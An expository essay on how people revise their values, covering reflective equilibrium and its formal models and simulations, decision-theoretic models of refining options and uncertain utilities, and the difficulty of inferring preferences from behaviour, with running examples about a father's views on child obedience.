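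John Rawls named the method and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He began with "considered judgements", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They set aside judgements they feel unsure of and look for principles that explain the rest. Suppose the father is sure that a grandchild should stop at the kerb when he shouts, and that his grown daughter need not ask permission to change jobs. He tries the principle that people should obey whoever knows better. It explains his judgement about the kerb, but it also implies that his daughter should obey a careers adviser. He can limit the principle to emergencies, or he can change his judgement about his daughter and accept that she should obey the adviser.

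Reflective equilibrium is fallibilist because both principles and judgements can be revised. Rawls treated even the convictions he relied on most, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, as only "provisional fixed points". A person relies on some judgements while revising others, as sailors on Neurath's boat stand on some planks while replacing others. An equilibrium is provisional too, since a new argument can upset it.

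Rawls was cautious about what the method achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he wrote in 1974 that it is "a kind of psychology" and does not presuppose objective moral truths. On that reading, the father may come to describe his moral outlook better without learning whether it is good.

### Narrow and wide

In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit his initial judgements and revises the few judgements that don't fit. Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels described this version but preferred a wide one, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Ideally he would consider every plausible principle and every argument. Rawls doubted that anyone could do that and compared his own theory with only a few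 familiar rivals.

Background theories help only if they have some independent support. Suppose the father defends obedience with a theory that children make poor decisions, and his only evidence is that children disobey. The theory then adds nothing to the judgement he started with. Daniels therefore required background theories to rest at least partly on judgements other than those the principles are meant to explain. If the father had instead learned how well children make decisions from studies of how they cross roads, the theory could count for or against his principle.

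### Bad judgements at the start

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that being confident of a moral judgement does not make it credible. Someone could make a set of baseless judgements fit together perfectly and still have only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath strengthened the objection in 2010 with the example of a judgement that people are morally required to kill at random. If someone makes this judgement calmly, confidently and with all the facts, it meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement.

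The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied that the justification comes from the process rather than from the starting judgements. The would-be killer has to compare his view with other principles and find out what else it commits him to. Kelly and McGrath would have people start only from judgements they are justified in holding. But people would then have to know already which judgements those are, and Scanlon wanted the method to help them find out.

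Scanlon's reply works better for ordinary people than for the killer, who may go through the whole process and still want to kill. Defenders compare the killer to a creationist who follows scientific procedure and reaches absurd conclusions. But a geologist can show fossils to the creationist, and there is no comparable evidence to show the killer.

Peter Singer's 2005 objection concerns judgements that nearly everyone shares. Joshua Greene and colleagues had found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they considered less personal ways of causing the same death. Singer suggested that people recoil from pushing because our ancestors could kill by pushing but had no trolleys to divert. He thought that difference had no moral importance, and concluded that such judgements should not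 guide moral theory.

A defender of wide equilibrium can accept all this and treat Singer's theory of where some judgements come from as a reason to trust those judgements less. Singer found this reply exasperating, because a method that can accommodate every criticism of itself seemed to him "close to vacuous". Scanlon granted most of the charge but denied that the method is empty, since people who follow it can't declare any class of judgements justified, or worthless, before they begin. That is a real restriction, but it doesn't settle whether the father should trust his feeling that children should keep quiet.

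### The pull of the starting point

Other critics object that the method is conservative. Baumberger and Brun describe a position in equilibrium as stable between a "conservative" pull from a person's initial commitments and a "progressive" pull from epistemic goals. If the conservative pull is too strong, the person will only make their prejudices more consistent.

Michael DePaul answered in 1993 that the method permits a complete change of mind, as when someone reads Marx or Nietzsche and abandons nearly everything he believed. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments more protection, because people can produce coherence too easily by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. She holds that a person should not give up an initial commitment without a reason, though the reason may come from something that had no initial appeal.

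Rawls's filter can also protect a bad starting point. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim came with hesitation and distress, so a strict follower of Rawls might discard it and keep the belief that Huck ought to hand Jim over. Joseph Raz objected in 1982 that a person's lack of confidence in a judgement makes them likely to give it up during reflection, but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. His objection seems right, particularly for people raised to be confident in mistaken judgements.

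*Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* raises a different doubt, arguing that we must assume the method has only a narrow range of applications. If so, nobody can count on it to drive change throughout philosophy, whether or not it is conservative.

### When two people end in different places

The father and his neighbour might each reach equilibrium, one against strict obedience and the other for it. Critics conclude that the method justifies both views and so amounts to relativism. Scanlon thought the two men should look for the points where their reasoning diverged. One may have started with a judgement the other lacks, or considered a principle the other never thought of. At each such point they can ask who decided better. If they find no fault on either side, Scanlon would say both views are equally justified, which he regarded as pluralism and not relativism.

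A single person could also reach different equilibria from the same judgements. Rawls acknowledged this and left it unresolved. In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave a reason to take it seriously. They found that the order in which cases were presented affected even professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

For decades both sides argued about such questions from what seemed plausible. Nobody had said exactly how to weigh a good fit between principles and judgements against staying close to one's initial judgements.

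### Putting numbers on the method

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) gives a formal model of narrow reflective equilibrium. It represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, with a fixed list of which sentences follow from which. A person's commitments, C, are the sentences that person accepts. The commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. The person's theory, T, is a consistent set of principles, which are sentences from the same pool. The theory's content is everything that follows from those principles.

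The model scores each combination of commitments and theory, given the initial commitments C₀:

Z(C, T | C₀) = αA · A(C, T) + αS · S(T) + αF · F(C | C₀)

The three weights add up to 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues gave 0.35 to account (A), 0.55 to systematicity (S) and 0.10 to faithfulness (F).

Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. For each sentence, the model adds a penalty of 1 if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and 0.3 if the theory implies something on which the person has no view. If the penalties add up to D and the pool has N sentences, not counting negations, then account is A = 1 − (D/N)². Squaring makes large misfits count disproportionately.

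Faithfulness uses the same formula to compare the present commitments with the initial ones. The penalty is 1 for each initial commitment that the person has dropped or reversed, and 0 for each new one. Systematicity is higher for theories that derive a lot from a few principles. A theory with p principles and q sentences in its content scores S = 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², so any theory with a single principle scores the maximum of 1.

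The person starts with commitments C₀ and an arbitrary theory. He first chooses the theory that scores highest with his current commitments. Then he keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that score highest with it. He repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

### The father gives up a principle

The main examples in the paper use seven sentences that are bare letters, but they could stand for these:

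1. Children should learn to manage without their parents.
2. Children should do as they are told without question.
3. A child may choose her own friends.
4. A child may ask for a reason before she obeys.
5. A child should stop at the kerb when a parent shouts.
6. Parents may punish a child for refusing politely.
7. A child should finish her dinner when told to.

Sentence 1 implies 3, 4, 5 and the negation of 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6, 7 and the negation of 4. These inferences are fixed in the model, though parents might dispute some of them.

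Suppose the father begins by accepting 2, 3, 4 and 5. He has contradicted himself, since unquestioning obedience rules out asking why. He first looks for a theory. Sentence 1 implies three of his commitments and contradicts the fourth, which adds a penalty of 1. It also implies two claims on which he had no view, sentence 1 itself and the negation of 6, which add 0.3 each. The penalties total 1.6, so account is 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.948, and the total score is 0.982. If he makes sentence 2 his theory instead, it contradicts his view about asking for reasons, does not imply that children may choose their friends, and adds three new claims. The penalties then total 2.9 and the total score falls to 0.940. No other theory scores higher than sentence 1, so he adopts it.

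He now revises his commitments by accepting sentence 1 and the negation of sentence 6, which does not reduce faithfulness. He then has to decide what to do about obedience.

| What he does with sentence 2 | Account | Faithfulness | Score | Score if the weights of account and faithfulness are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9929 | 0.9980 |
| Drops it and takes no view | 0.9982 | 0.9796 | 0.9973 | 0.9927 |
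| Accepts its negation | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9980 | 0.9929 |

With the original weights, he rejects unquestioning obedience. His commitments then match his theory exactly, so he has nothing left to change. Beisbart and colleagues reach the same end point for this example and note that it removes the contradiction.

The last column shows that the result depends heavily on the weights. If the weight of faithfulness is 0.35 and the weight of account is 0.10, the father keeps sentence 2 and the process stops with the contradiction still there. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this a reflective equilibrium, because they require the commitments and the theory to be consistent. They also define a *full* equilibrium, which must have the highest score of any possible state and a theory that implies all the commitments and nothing else. The father reaches a full equilibrium with the original weights.

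### Why the process has to stop

The father changes his theory or his commitments only when the change raises his score, so he can't return to an earlier state, which had a lower score. He can accept, reject or ignore each of the seven sentences, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments, and the number of theories is also finite. He must therefore eventually run out of improvements, and the state where he stops is called a fixed point.

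A fixed point need not have the highest possible score. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare the possible states to squares on a chessboard. A person who changes only his theory or only his commitments can see just one row or column at a time, so he may miss a better square that requires changing both at once.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the model 500 times from random initial commitments and found that 95% of the fixed points had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they varied the weights in another 500 runs, the figures fell to 88% and 65%.

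One of their examples shows path dependence. Suppose the father begins with all five particular judgements, sentences 3 to 7, and no general view. He can systematise most of them with either sentence 1 or sentence 2, and the two options score the same. The model breaks ties at random, so two fathers with identical judgements and weights can reach opposite views on obedience without either making a mistake by the model's rules.

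### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, generated 13,000 random sets of inferences among seven sentences and gave each two random sets of initial commitments. He changed the weights to 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, after searching for weights that often produce full equilibria. Even so, only 13,621 of the 26,000 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and he left the rest out of his analysis.

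Of those 13,621 starting points, 77% led to a single full equilibrium however the model broke ties. Different starting points led to the same equilibrium much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to just one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) had the same one for both points.

Freivogel also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. Two people's views are compatible if both could be true together. Among the pairs he compared, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Part of this increase comes from people removing contradictions within their own views, since a set of commitments that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set. But the views also became more similar, from an average of 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

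The preference for simple theories seems to cause much of this. When Freivogel raised the weight of systematicity to 0.55, compatibility rose from 18% to 57%. With a weight of only 0.10, it rose from 13% to 23%, and similarity hardly changed. Two people who both prefer simple theories choose from a shorter list, so they agree more often. Their agreement is evidence for the theory they choose only if simpler ethical theories are more likely to be true, and the simulations include no assumption about whether they are.

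Some critics say that the method lets anyone justify anything. Freivogel tested this by starting from every possible set of initial commitments in 30 random structures. In a typical structure, about 870 starting sets led to full equilibria, but they led to only about 22 different ones. The method thus eliminates most combinations of views. Yet in all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation in another, so any single claim could be justified from some starting point.

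Freivogel is not troubled by this, because people who discover that they disagree can reconsider. His simulated people can't reconsider in this way, because none of them knows what the others think.

### Ten people with the same intuitions

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled people who meet cases one at a time, as readers of philosophical thought experiments do. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how far other cases can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. With five features, there are 128 principles that cover some cases but not all, so two people choosing among them at random would pick the same one less than 1% of the time.

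The person has intuitions about whether to accept or reject some cases. If an intuition conflicts with the principle, he can suppress it, move the central case, change the tolerance or postpone the case. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the rules so that everyone eventually reaches an equilibrium, then counted how many different equilibria a group of ten reached.

When the ten simulated agents had little in common, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Sharing a starting principle greatly reduced that number, but the agents still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict gave them another choice to make. They agreed most when they shared a starting principle, habits for resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the number of intuitions and the order of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter thought it very unlikely that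 real people would share so much. Even having the same principle, intuitions and order of cases did not guarantee agreement.

This undermines the common explanation that people reach different equilibria only because they start from different judgements. However, the model may exaggerate the effect, because people in it never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so an early choice restricts all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to ensure that everyone reaches an equilibrium. People who could reopen old cases might diverge less, or might never reach one.

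Like Freivogel's, their simulated people don't talk to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree because their members do talk. For example, courts treat earlier decisions as binding, and philosophy teachers tell students which verdict on a thought experiment is the usual one. Such practices would produce agreement even if the first court had decided badly.

Rawls hoped that citizens with different religious and moral doctrines could each reach an equilibrium that supports the same political principles. Researchers have proposed testing whether this is possible with a version of the formal model in which people have limited powers of reasoning. The test would focus on how the doctrines connect logically with the political principles.

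### Changing the settings

Freivogel and Cacean ran the most extensive check of the 2021 model, with 576,000 combinations of settings. They used 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model (report, *Introduction*). Two versions used unsquared penalties instead of squared ones, and two let a person change his mind about only one sentence at a time.

The results varied so much with the settings that the report draws no general conclusion about how well the model performs. Its *Summary* describes full equilibria as rather rare overall, though most versions removed contradictions reasonably well. As the pool of sentences grew, changing one sentence at a time became less likely to lead to the best state, which matters for anyone who recommends piecemeal revision of values. Even the largest pool had only nine sentences and their negations. Running the original model on a realistic reconstruction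 of one famous article about trolleys, with 25 sentences, would require comparing about 850 billion sets of commitments at a single step.

Freivogel and Cacean also proved that, in the two versions with plain penalties, the theory in every best state matches the commitments exactly if account has even slightly more weight than faithfulness. If faithfulness has slightly more weight, the person keeps all his initial commitments in every best state. The father's decision about sentence 2 changed at the same threshold.

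Whether the method is too conservative depends on the weights, as Beisbart and colleagues had already argued. *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (Freivogel 2024) addresses the charge. In simulations, the model has done better than procedures designed to be conservative, but only with some weights, generally those that favour account and systematicity. A defender can therefore answer that reflective equilibrium need not be conservative. A critic can reply that no argument has yet shown which weights a person ought to use, and that someone attached to their prejudices will give faithfulness a large weight.

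### What counts as an improvement

In these models, a change counts as an improvement if it raises the score. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls, but this follows from the rule that people accept only changes that raise it, so the proof is not evidence that people end up with better values.

A change to the father's example shows this. Suppose he begins with the same commitments, except that he has a view about finishing dinner (sentence 7) and none about choosing friends (sentence 3). Sentence 2 now fits his commitments as well as sentence 1 did before, with penalties of 1.6. He makes unquestioning obedience his theory and gives up the view that a child may ask for a reason. His final score is 0.9980, the same as when he rejected obedience. In both versions he removes a contradiction and reaches a full equilibrium. Starting with a view about dinner instead of one about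 friends changed which of his values he would later call a mistake.

Real people would resist this, because they care more about some judgements than others. The model counts all commitments equally, though Beisbart and colleagues say a modeller could easily weight them. Weights would make the result less arbitrary, but they would have to come from the person whose commitments are being modelled. A father who felt most strongly about obedience would give that commitment the largest weight and so keep it.

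Faithfulness ties people to judgements that may be wrong, but Freivogel and Cacean excluded the setting that gives it no weight, because the best states would then be all those in which a person holds one principle and exactly what follows from it. "Children should do as they are told" and "children should learn to manage" would score the same, whatever the person believed at first. The initial commitments are the only part of the score that depends on what the person cares about, so a modeller can't make the method independent of the starting point without making it unable to favour one value over another.

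People with terrible values can also get a perfect score. If Caligula begins with one principle in favour of suffering and accepts everything that follows from it, he scores 1 before he has reflected at all.

Consistency is a better candidate for real progress. If the father's initial commitments contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. But he may give up a correct one instead, as Huck could have done, and he might add errors, since he also accepts whatever else his new theory implies.

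The model's pool of sentences is fixed, so it also leaves out changes that come from learning to describe a new value. The father came to care about respect once he had found the word for it, but a person in the model has every sentence from the beginning and can only choose among values he can already describe.

A modeller could test whether the procedure reduces error by marking some sentences as correct in advance and counting how many of them people accept before and after. The simulations described here measure agreement, consistency and the score itself, but none includes a list of correct sentences. Adding one would be easy in an invented world, and the results might show which starting points and weights lead towards the correct sentences. Applying those results to the father would first require knowing whether he had started near the truth.

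## Models of choice under uncertainty about one's values

Most decision theorists take a person's values as given and don't ask whether they are correct. They represent these values by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. When outcomes are uncertain, a rational person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This fits the view, defined in Fehige's *Instrumentalism*, that people can choose means more or less rationally, but their ends are neither rational nor irrational.

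### Why a fixed utility function makes every change a loss

Suppose U is the father's utility function at thirty, and a persuasive book would replace it with U′. If he doesn't read the book, he will choose a, the option that scores highest on U. If he reads it, he will choose b, the option that scores highest on U′. Nothing scores higher than a on U, so U(b) ≤ U(a). The book therefore can't improve his choices as judged by U, and it makes them worse whenever b scores lower than a on U. If U gives a strict household 10 and an easy-going one 4, and the book would move him from the first to the second, reading it lowers his score on U by 6. He would agree to read it only for some side benefit, such as a quieter marriage.

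This assumes that he has no doubts about U. If he suspected that U was mistaken, he might read the book to find out. But Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, sets out an argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that nobody can learn a final end, something valued for its own sake. A blow to the head might change what someone values, but that isn't learning. Learning means adjusting something in response to a measure of error, and that measure needs a standard of success. If people adjust an end to meet a further standard, the end was only a means, and the standard is their real final end. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, learned by playing itself that a queen is worth more than a knight. It still gives up its queen when that wins the game, and no number of games could teach it to value winning less.

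If the argument is right, the father may have learned that obedience does little for his children's welfare, but he can't have learned to care about their welfare. However, the argument shows only that he needs some standard whenever he revises an end, not that he must use the same one every time. Similarly, Neurath's sailors can stand on different planks as they rebuild their ship.

### Making an end more specific

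Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, argued that people can reason about ends by making them more specific, which differs from finding means to an end and from deducing what a rule requires. Roughly, a new end specifies an old one if it adds relevant detail about when, how or towards whom to act, and if whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. For example, "teach my children to stop when someone shouts a warning" specifies "keep my children safe".

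Some ends are useless until someone specifies them. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a planned transit system that was to carry each passenger to their destination without changes or intermediate stops. French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on it in the 1970s and 1980s. A commuter stuck in traffic might say "build it", but engineers can't order parts until they have decided what to build.

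"Bring up my children well" is just as thin. The father first specified it as raising obedient children and later as raising independent ones, so he could say he had the same end all along and came to understand it better. Petersen reads *A Christmas Carol* similarly. Scrooge seems to replace the end of hoarding money with that of spreading good cheer, but perhaps he always wanted to be happy and misunderstood what that involved.

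But many incompatible ends can specify the same vague one, and someone has to choose between them. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson proposes choosing the one that fits best with all of one's other ends. As with reflective equilibrium, a strict man and an easy-going man could each pass this test. Petersen adds that an agent who always seeks the best fit could be said to have one fixed final end after all, coherence. Richardson would disagree. In a passage quoted by Garver, a philosopher who reviewed the book, he writes that a "sovereign deliberator", not an ultimate principle, closes the argument. That avoids a hidden final end, but the father was also sovereign at thirty, when he decided in favour of obedience.

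People can also drop an end instead of specifying it. Garver describes someone who wants to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more she learns about medicine. Garver also suggests that some people have practical reasons for refusing to reason about ends at all. An end supported by reason may later be overturned by a better argument, and people who treasure the end may prefer not to take that risk.

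### Refining before choosing

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) ask whether a person should expect to gain from making her options and values more specific before she acts. They wanted a counterpart to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational person's expected utility.

They use a framework in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability, P, and a utility, U. A person begins with a short list of broadly described acts. In a binary refinement, she splits one of these acts, A, into two narrower ones that she had not previously distinguished, "A in the first way" and "A in the second way". She then gives them utilities u₁ and u₂. The probability that she would do A in the first way, if she does A, is q.

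She doesn't know in advance what u₁, u₂ and q will turn out to be, but she has expectations about them. London and Mohseni impose two conditions on these. The first is the refinement reflection principle, which says that her present valuation of A must equal the valuation she expects to have after refining it:

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

E is the average over everything she thinks she might find. If she expected to think better of A after reflection, she should already think better of it. The second condition, refinement uncertainty, is that she assigns a positive probability to finding that u₁ and u₂ differ.

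The main theorem is that refining the act she currently ranks highest, A, strictly increases the expected utility of her best option. Refining lets her pick the better part of A, where before she had to accept A as a bundle. The larger of the parts' utilities, u₁ and u₂, is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ and both weights are positive. Since she thinks u₁ and u₂ may differ, her expectation of the larger is higher than her expectation of the weighted average. By the reflection principle, the expected weighted average is U₀(A), the value of her best option before refining.

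### Sunday lunch

Suppose the father is deciding how to run Sunday lunch with his grandchildren. He can insist on table manners, which he values at 6, or let the children run about, which he values at 5. He has not yet distinguished insisting with an explanation from insisting without one. He thinks there is an even chance that the difference won't matter to him, in which case both are worth 6. Otherwise, insisting with an explanation is worth 10 and insisting without one is worth 2. In either case q is ½.

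The reflection principle holds because he expects an average value of ½ × 6 + ½ × (½ × 10 + ½ × 2) = 6. But he expects his *best* option to be worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 10 = 8, so he gains 2 by thinking before lunch.

He would gain even if reflection might make him value table manners less overall. Suppose he will value the two ways of insisting either at 10 and 8 or at 4 and 2, with equal probability. The average is still 6. In the second case he lets the children run about, which is worth 5, so his best option has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5.

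London and Mohseni measure value inconsistently. When they introduce the value of refinement, they define an option's value as its probability times its utility (P × U), but the theorem and its proof use U alone. If the father thinks he is equally likely to insist on manners or let the children run about, insisting on manners starts with a P × U value of 3 and letting them run about with 2.5. In the first version of the example, splitting the first option leaves each half with a probability of ¼. If the halves have utilities of 10 and 2, the better one scores 2.5. If both have a utility of 6, each scores 1.5, and the best score is the 2.5 for letting the children run about. His best score therefore falls from 3 to 2.5 whatever he discovers, so refinement looks like a loss when value is measured as P × U.

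The product is almost certainly a mistake. It lowers an option's score just because he has described the option more narrowly, and he has no reason to count an act as worse because he is unlikely to choose it. The theorem holds if U alone measures value.

Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni show that if the time spent on each refinement has the same value and the expected gains shrink towards zero, a person should keep refining until the next expected gain is worth less than the time it takes. The father should think about lunch if the time that takes is worth less than 2 to him.

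### What the gain consists of

A refinement helps only if the person can choose between the narrower acts. The father could also divide "insist on manners" into two cases, one where the children thank him one day and one where they resent it. The two cases may differ greatly in value, but he can't choose between them. London and Mohseni avoid this problem by defining the narrower propositions as acts.

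The theorem also assumes that the refined valuation is correct. If the father values one way of insisting at 10 after reflection, the model counts it as worth 10. Suppose that the two ways are equally good, and that he rates them 10 and 2 only because one child happened to smile when he last explained himself. The model still shows a gain when he has gained nothing, and the more his ratings vary on reflection, the larger that gain is. Decision analysts call a related problem the optimizer's curse, which is that the highest of several unreliable estimates is often too high.

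The reflection principle, which prevents him from expecting reflection to raise or lower his valuations overall, is a plausible safeguard against this only if he already trusts the process. If Winston Smith had foreseen that torture would make him value the Party, the principle would have required him to value it beforehand. He could refuse to count torture as refinement, but then he would have to say which processes do count, and the same difficulty arises for idealisation.

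Caligula satisfies both conditions easily. He can divide "use the rack" into using it quickly and using it slowly, and should expect to gain by doing so. London and Mohseni prove that people should expect to do better by their own standards if they refine before they act. They describe rationality as the work of making a utility function "worthy of calculation", but their theorem doesn't show that the refined function is more worthy than the old one in any other sense.

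This still improves on the fixed utility function, under which the father had a reason to avoid the book. If he thinks he has described his options or values too coarsely, he has a reason to examine them, and he can recognize that reason without a final standard.

### The arborist and the baker

In London and Mohseni's main example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. At first, they see only two options, to divide it or fight over all of it, and any extra share for one is a loss for the other. Then they ask what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for her pastries. If he takes the seeds and she takes the rind, both do better than with half an orange each.

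Neither of them discovers that growing trees or baking is less worthwhile than they had thought. They have refined their options, but correcting a value would require more. London and Mohseni say they are modelling how a person specifies more precisely the commitments they already endorse. The father's change was partly this kind of specification if he had always cared about respect but had never distinguished it from obedience.

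London and Mohseni generalise the example in two further theorems. One concerns zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If one player refines an act, and both think the new payoffs may not be exactly opposed, then the expected combined payoff of the best equilibrium is above zero. However, the proof relies on assumptions that the theorem doesn't state, including that changes which please one player don't tend to displease the other. London and Mohseni note that chess players gain nothing in this way, because the rules keep their interests opposed.

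The other theorem concerns bargaining under John Nash's rule, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. According to the theorem, both bargainers expect higher payoffs when they discover that the thing they are dividing has two parts, which they may weight differently. If their tastes are perfectly complementary, as in the orange story, both payoffs double. But the proof relies on the claim that nobody does worse under Nash's rule when more agreements become possible, which isn't true in general. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975 because of failures of this kind. The theorem may still be true for the symmetric bargainers it describes, but it needs another proof.

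Real bargainers can also end up worse off by examining more closely what they are dividing. Two sisters may be happy to split their mother's belongings by weight until they look through them and discover that they both want the letters.

### Choosing without settling the conflict

Petersen retells a story about the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who was agonising over whether to leave Columbia University for Harvard. When a colleague told him to apply his own theories, he reportedly answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." Raiffa later said that he and his wife had in fact scored and weighed ten objectives. Petersen imagines scores for three of these objectives, and the table adds a third, middling university and two possible sets of weights.

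| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Average with weights 5, 3, 2 | Average with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| Third university | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Standard theory requires the Raiffas to settle on one set of weights. The American philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory for people who can't do this, because they lack the time or because there is no single rate of exchange between their values. His theory considers every possible weighting and counts an option as admissible if it comes first under at least one of them. Harvard and Columbia are both admissible, but the third university isn't, because under every weighting either Harvard or Columbia scores higher, even though it beats Harvard on culture and Columbia on the other two values. If several options remain, people can use a second-order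 value to choose between them. The Raiffas might want to avoid any very low score, which favours Columbia because its lowest score is 5 and Harvard's is 4.

Levi's procedure lets them act without pretending to have resolved the conflict. It doesn't determine which weights are right, and they could choose Columbia today and Harvard next year without correcting anything.

London and Mohseni describe Levi as searching for the right weights among fixed values, and suggest that refining the options can sometimes make the weights unnecessary. The Raiffas might divide "accept Harvard" into moving there for good and moving there but spending the summers in New York. If spending the summers in New York scored 7, 8 and 9, it would be at least as good as every alternative on every objective, so they could choose it whatever the weights. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability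 of revealing such an option, provided the person doesn't rule it out beforehand. That probability could be very small, so the theorem gives the Raiffas a reason to look for such an option but no assurance of finding one.

### Trying things out

After doing the calculations, the Raiffas also tested their decision by committing themselves in every way except formally and waiting a week to see how they slept. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled this kind of learning by treating a person as uncertain about her own utility function. She predicts how much she will enjoy something, tries it, and uses any difference between prediction and experience to revise her estimate by Bayes's rule.

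Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that she is an opera lover, and believes that an opera lover would enjoy 80% of performances and anyone else would enjoy 30%. If she enjoys her first performance, the probability that she is an opera lover rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. If she enjoys a second, it rises to 88%. It makes sense for her to try opera while she is young, because what she learns will guide her choices for longer. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) therefore describes early exploration as an investment in information.

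The opera-goer can correct her estimate of her taste in this model because her enjoyment doesn't depend on what she predicted. But the model assumes that her taste already existed and didn't change as she listened. If the first performance trained her ear, she enjoyed the second partly because she had changed, and she will wrongly conclude that she had always loved opera. Her enjoyment is also evidence only of what she enjoys. By the same calculation, a man who tries bullying and enjoys it will become more confident that it suits him.

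### Adding up one's selves

Values that change need a different model. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that people should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, much as a committee might pool its members' opinions.

A lawyer might value her present job at 6 and a partnership at 4, but expect to value the partnership at 9 if she accepts it. If she stays, she expects to still value her present job at 6, so that job scores 6 however she weights her present and future selves. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present and future selves equal weight, the partnership scores 6.5 and she should accept it. If she instead gives her present self three quarters of the weight and her future self one quarter, the partnership scores 5.25 and she should refuse it.

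This is fairer than letting either self decide alone, and it applies to transformative experiences too. The result depends on how much weight each self gets. If the lawyer gives more weight to the selves she has most in common with, she favours whatever she values now. If she gives every self some weight, she includes any who have been corrupted, as Winston has been when he comes to love Big Brother in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. She could give corrupted selves no weight, but then she has to judge which of her selves has better values, and she can't work that out by averaging.

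### Telling values from mistakes

All these models begin by assigning numbers to what a person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't work out these numbers from the person's behaviour alone, and so can't tell from it where the person falls short of their values. They were studying machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

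One model describes a person by a reward function, R, which records what he values, and a planner, p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all his biases and blunders. His policy, π, is what he would do in every possible situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to work out both p and R.

Suppose the father shouts whenever a grandchild answers back. He may value obedience and shout because it works. He may value a peaceful house but lose his temper. Or he may value defiance but plan so badly that he always does what serves it worst. All three explanations fit his behavior, but his shouting is a mistake only under the last two.

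Armstrong and Mindermann show that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. Observing the person for longer doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the observer acts on the wrong reward function, the person may lose at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, gives an observer little reason to reject the third reading of the father, however absurdly contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Once a program describes the father's behaviour, it takes only a few more lines to add that he values nothing and just behaves this way, or that he values doing exactly what he does and always succeeds. These are among the simplest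 explanations possible. A sensible account of his values and biases can also be changed by reversing the sign of both. In the reversed account, he wants the opposite of everything he wants in the sensible one, and plans so as to get as little of it as possible. His behaviour is exactly the same, and the description is hardly any longer.

These proofs depend on a "reasonable" programming language, because in a language designed for the purpose, a single character could stand for the sensible account. The further claim that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported mostly by informal arguments. A full account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the digits of their social security number changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People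 also disagree about what counts as irrational, and a person's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

Yet people constantly distinguish one another's values from their mistakes, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. The father's testimony doesn't solve the problem, because what he says about himself is also behaviour that someone has to interpret.

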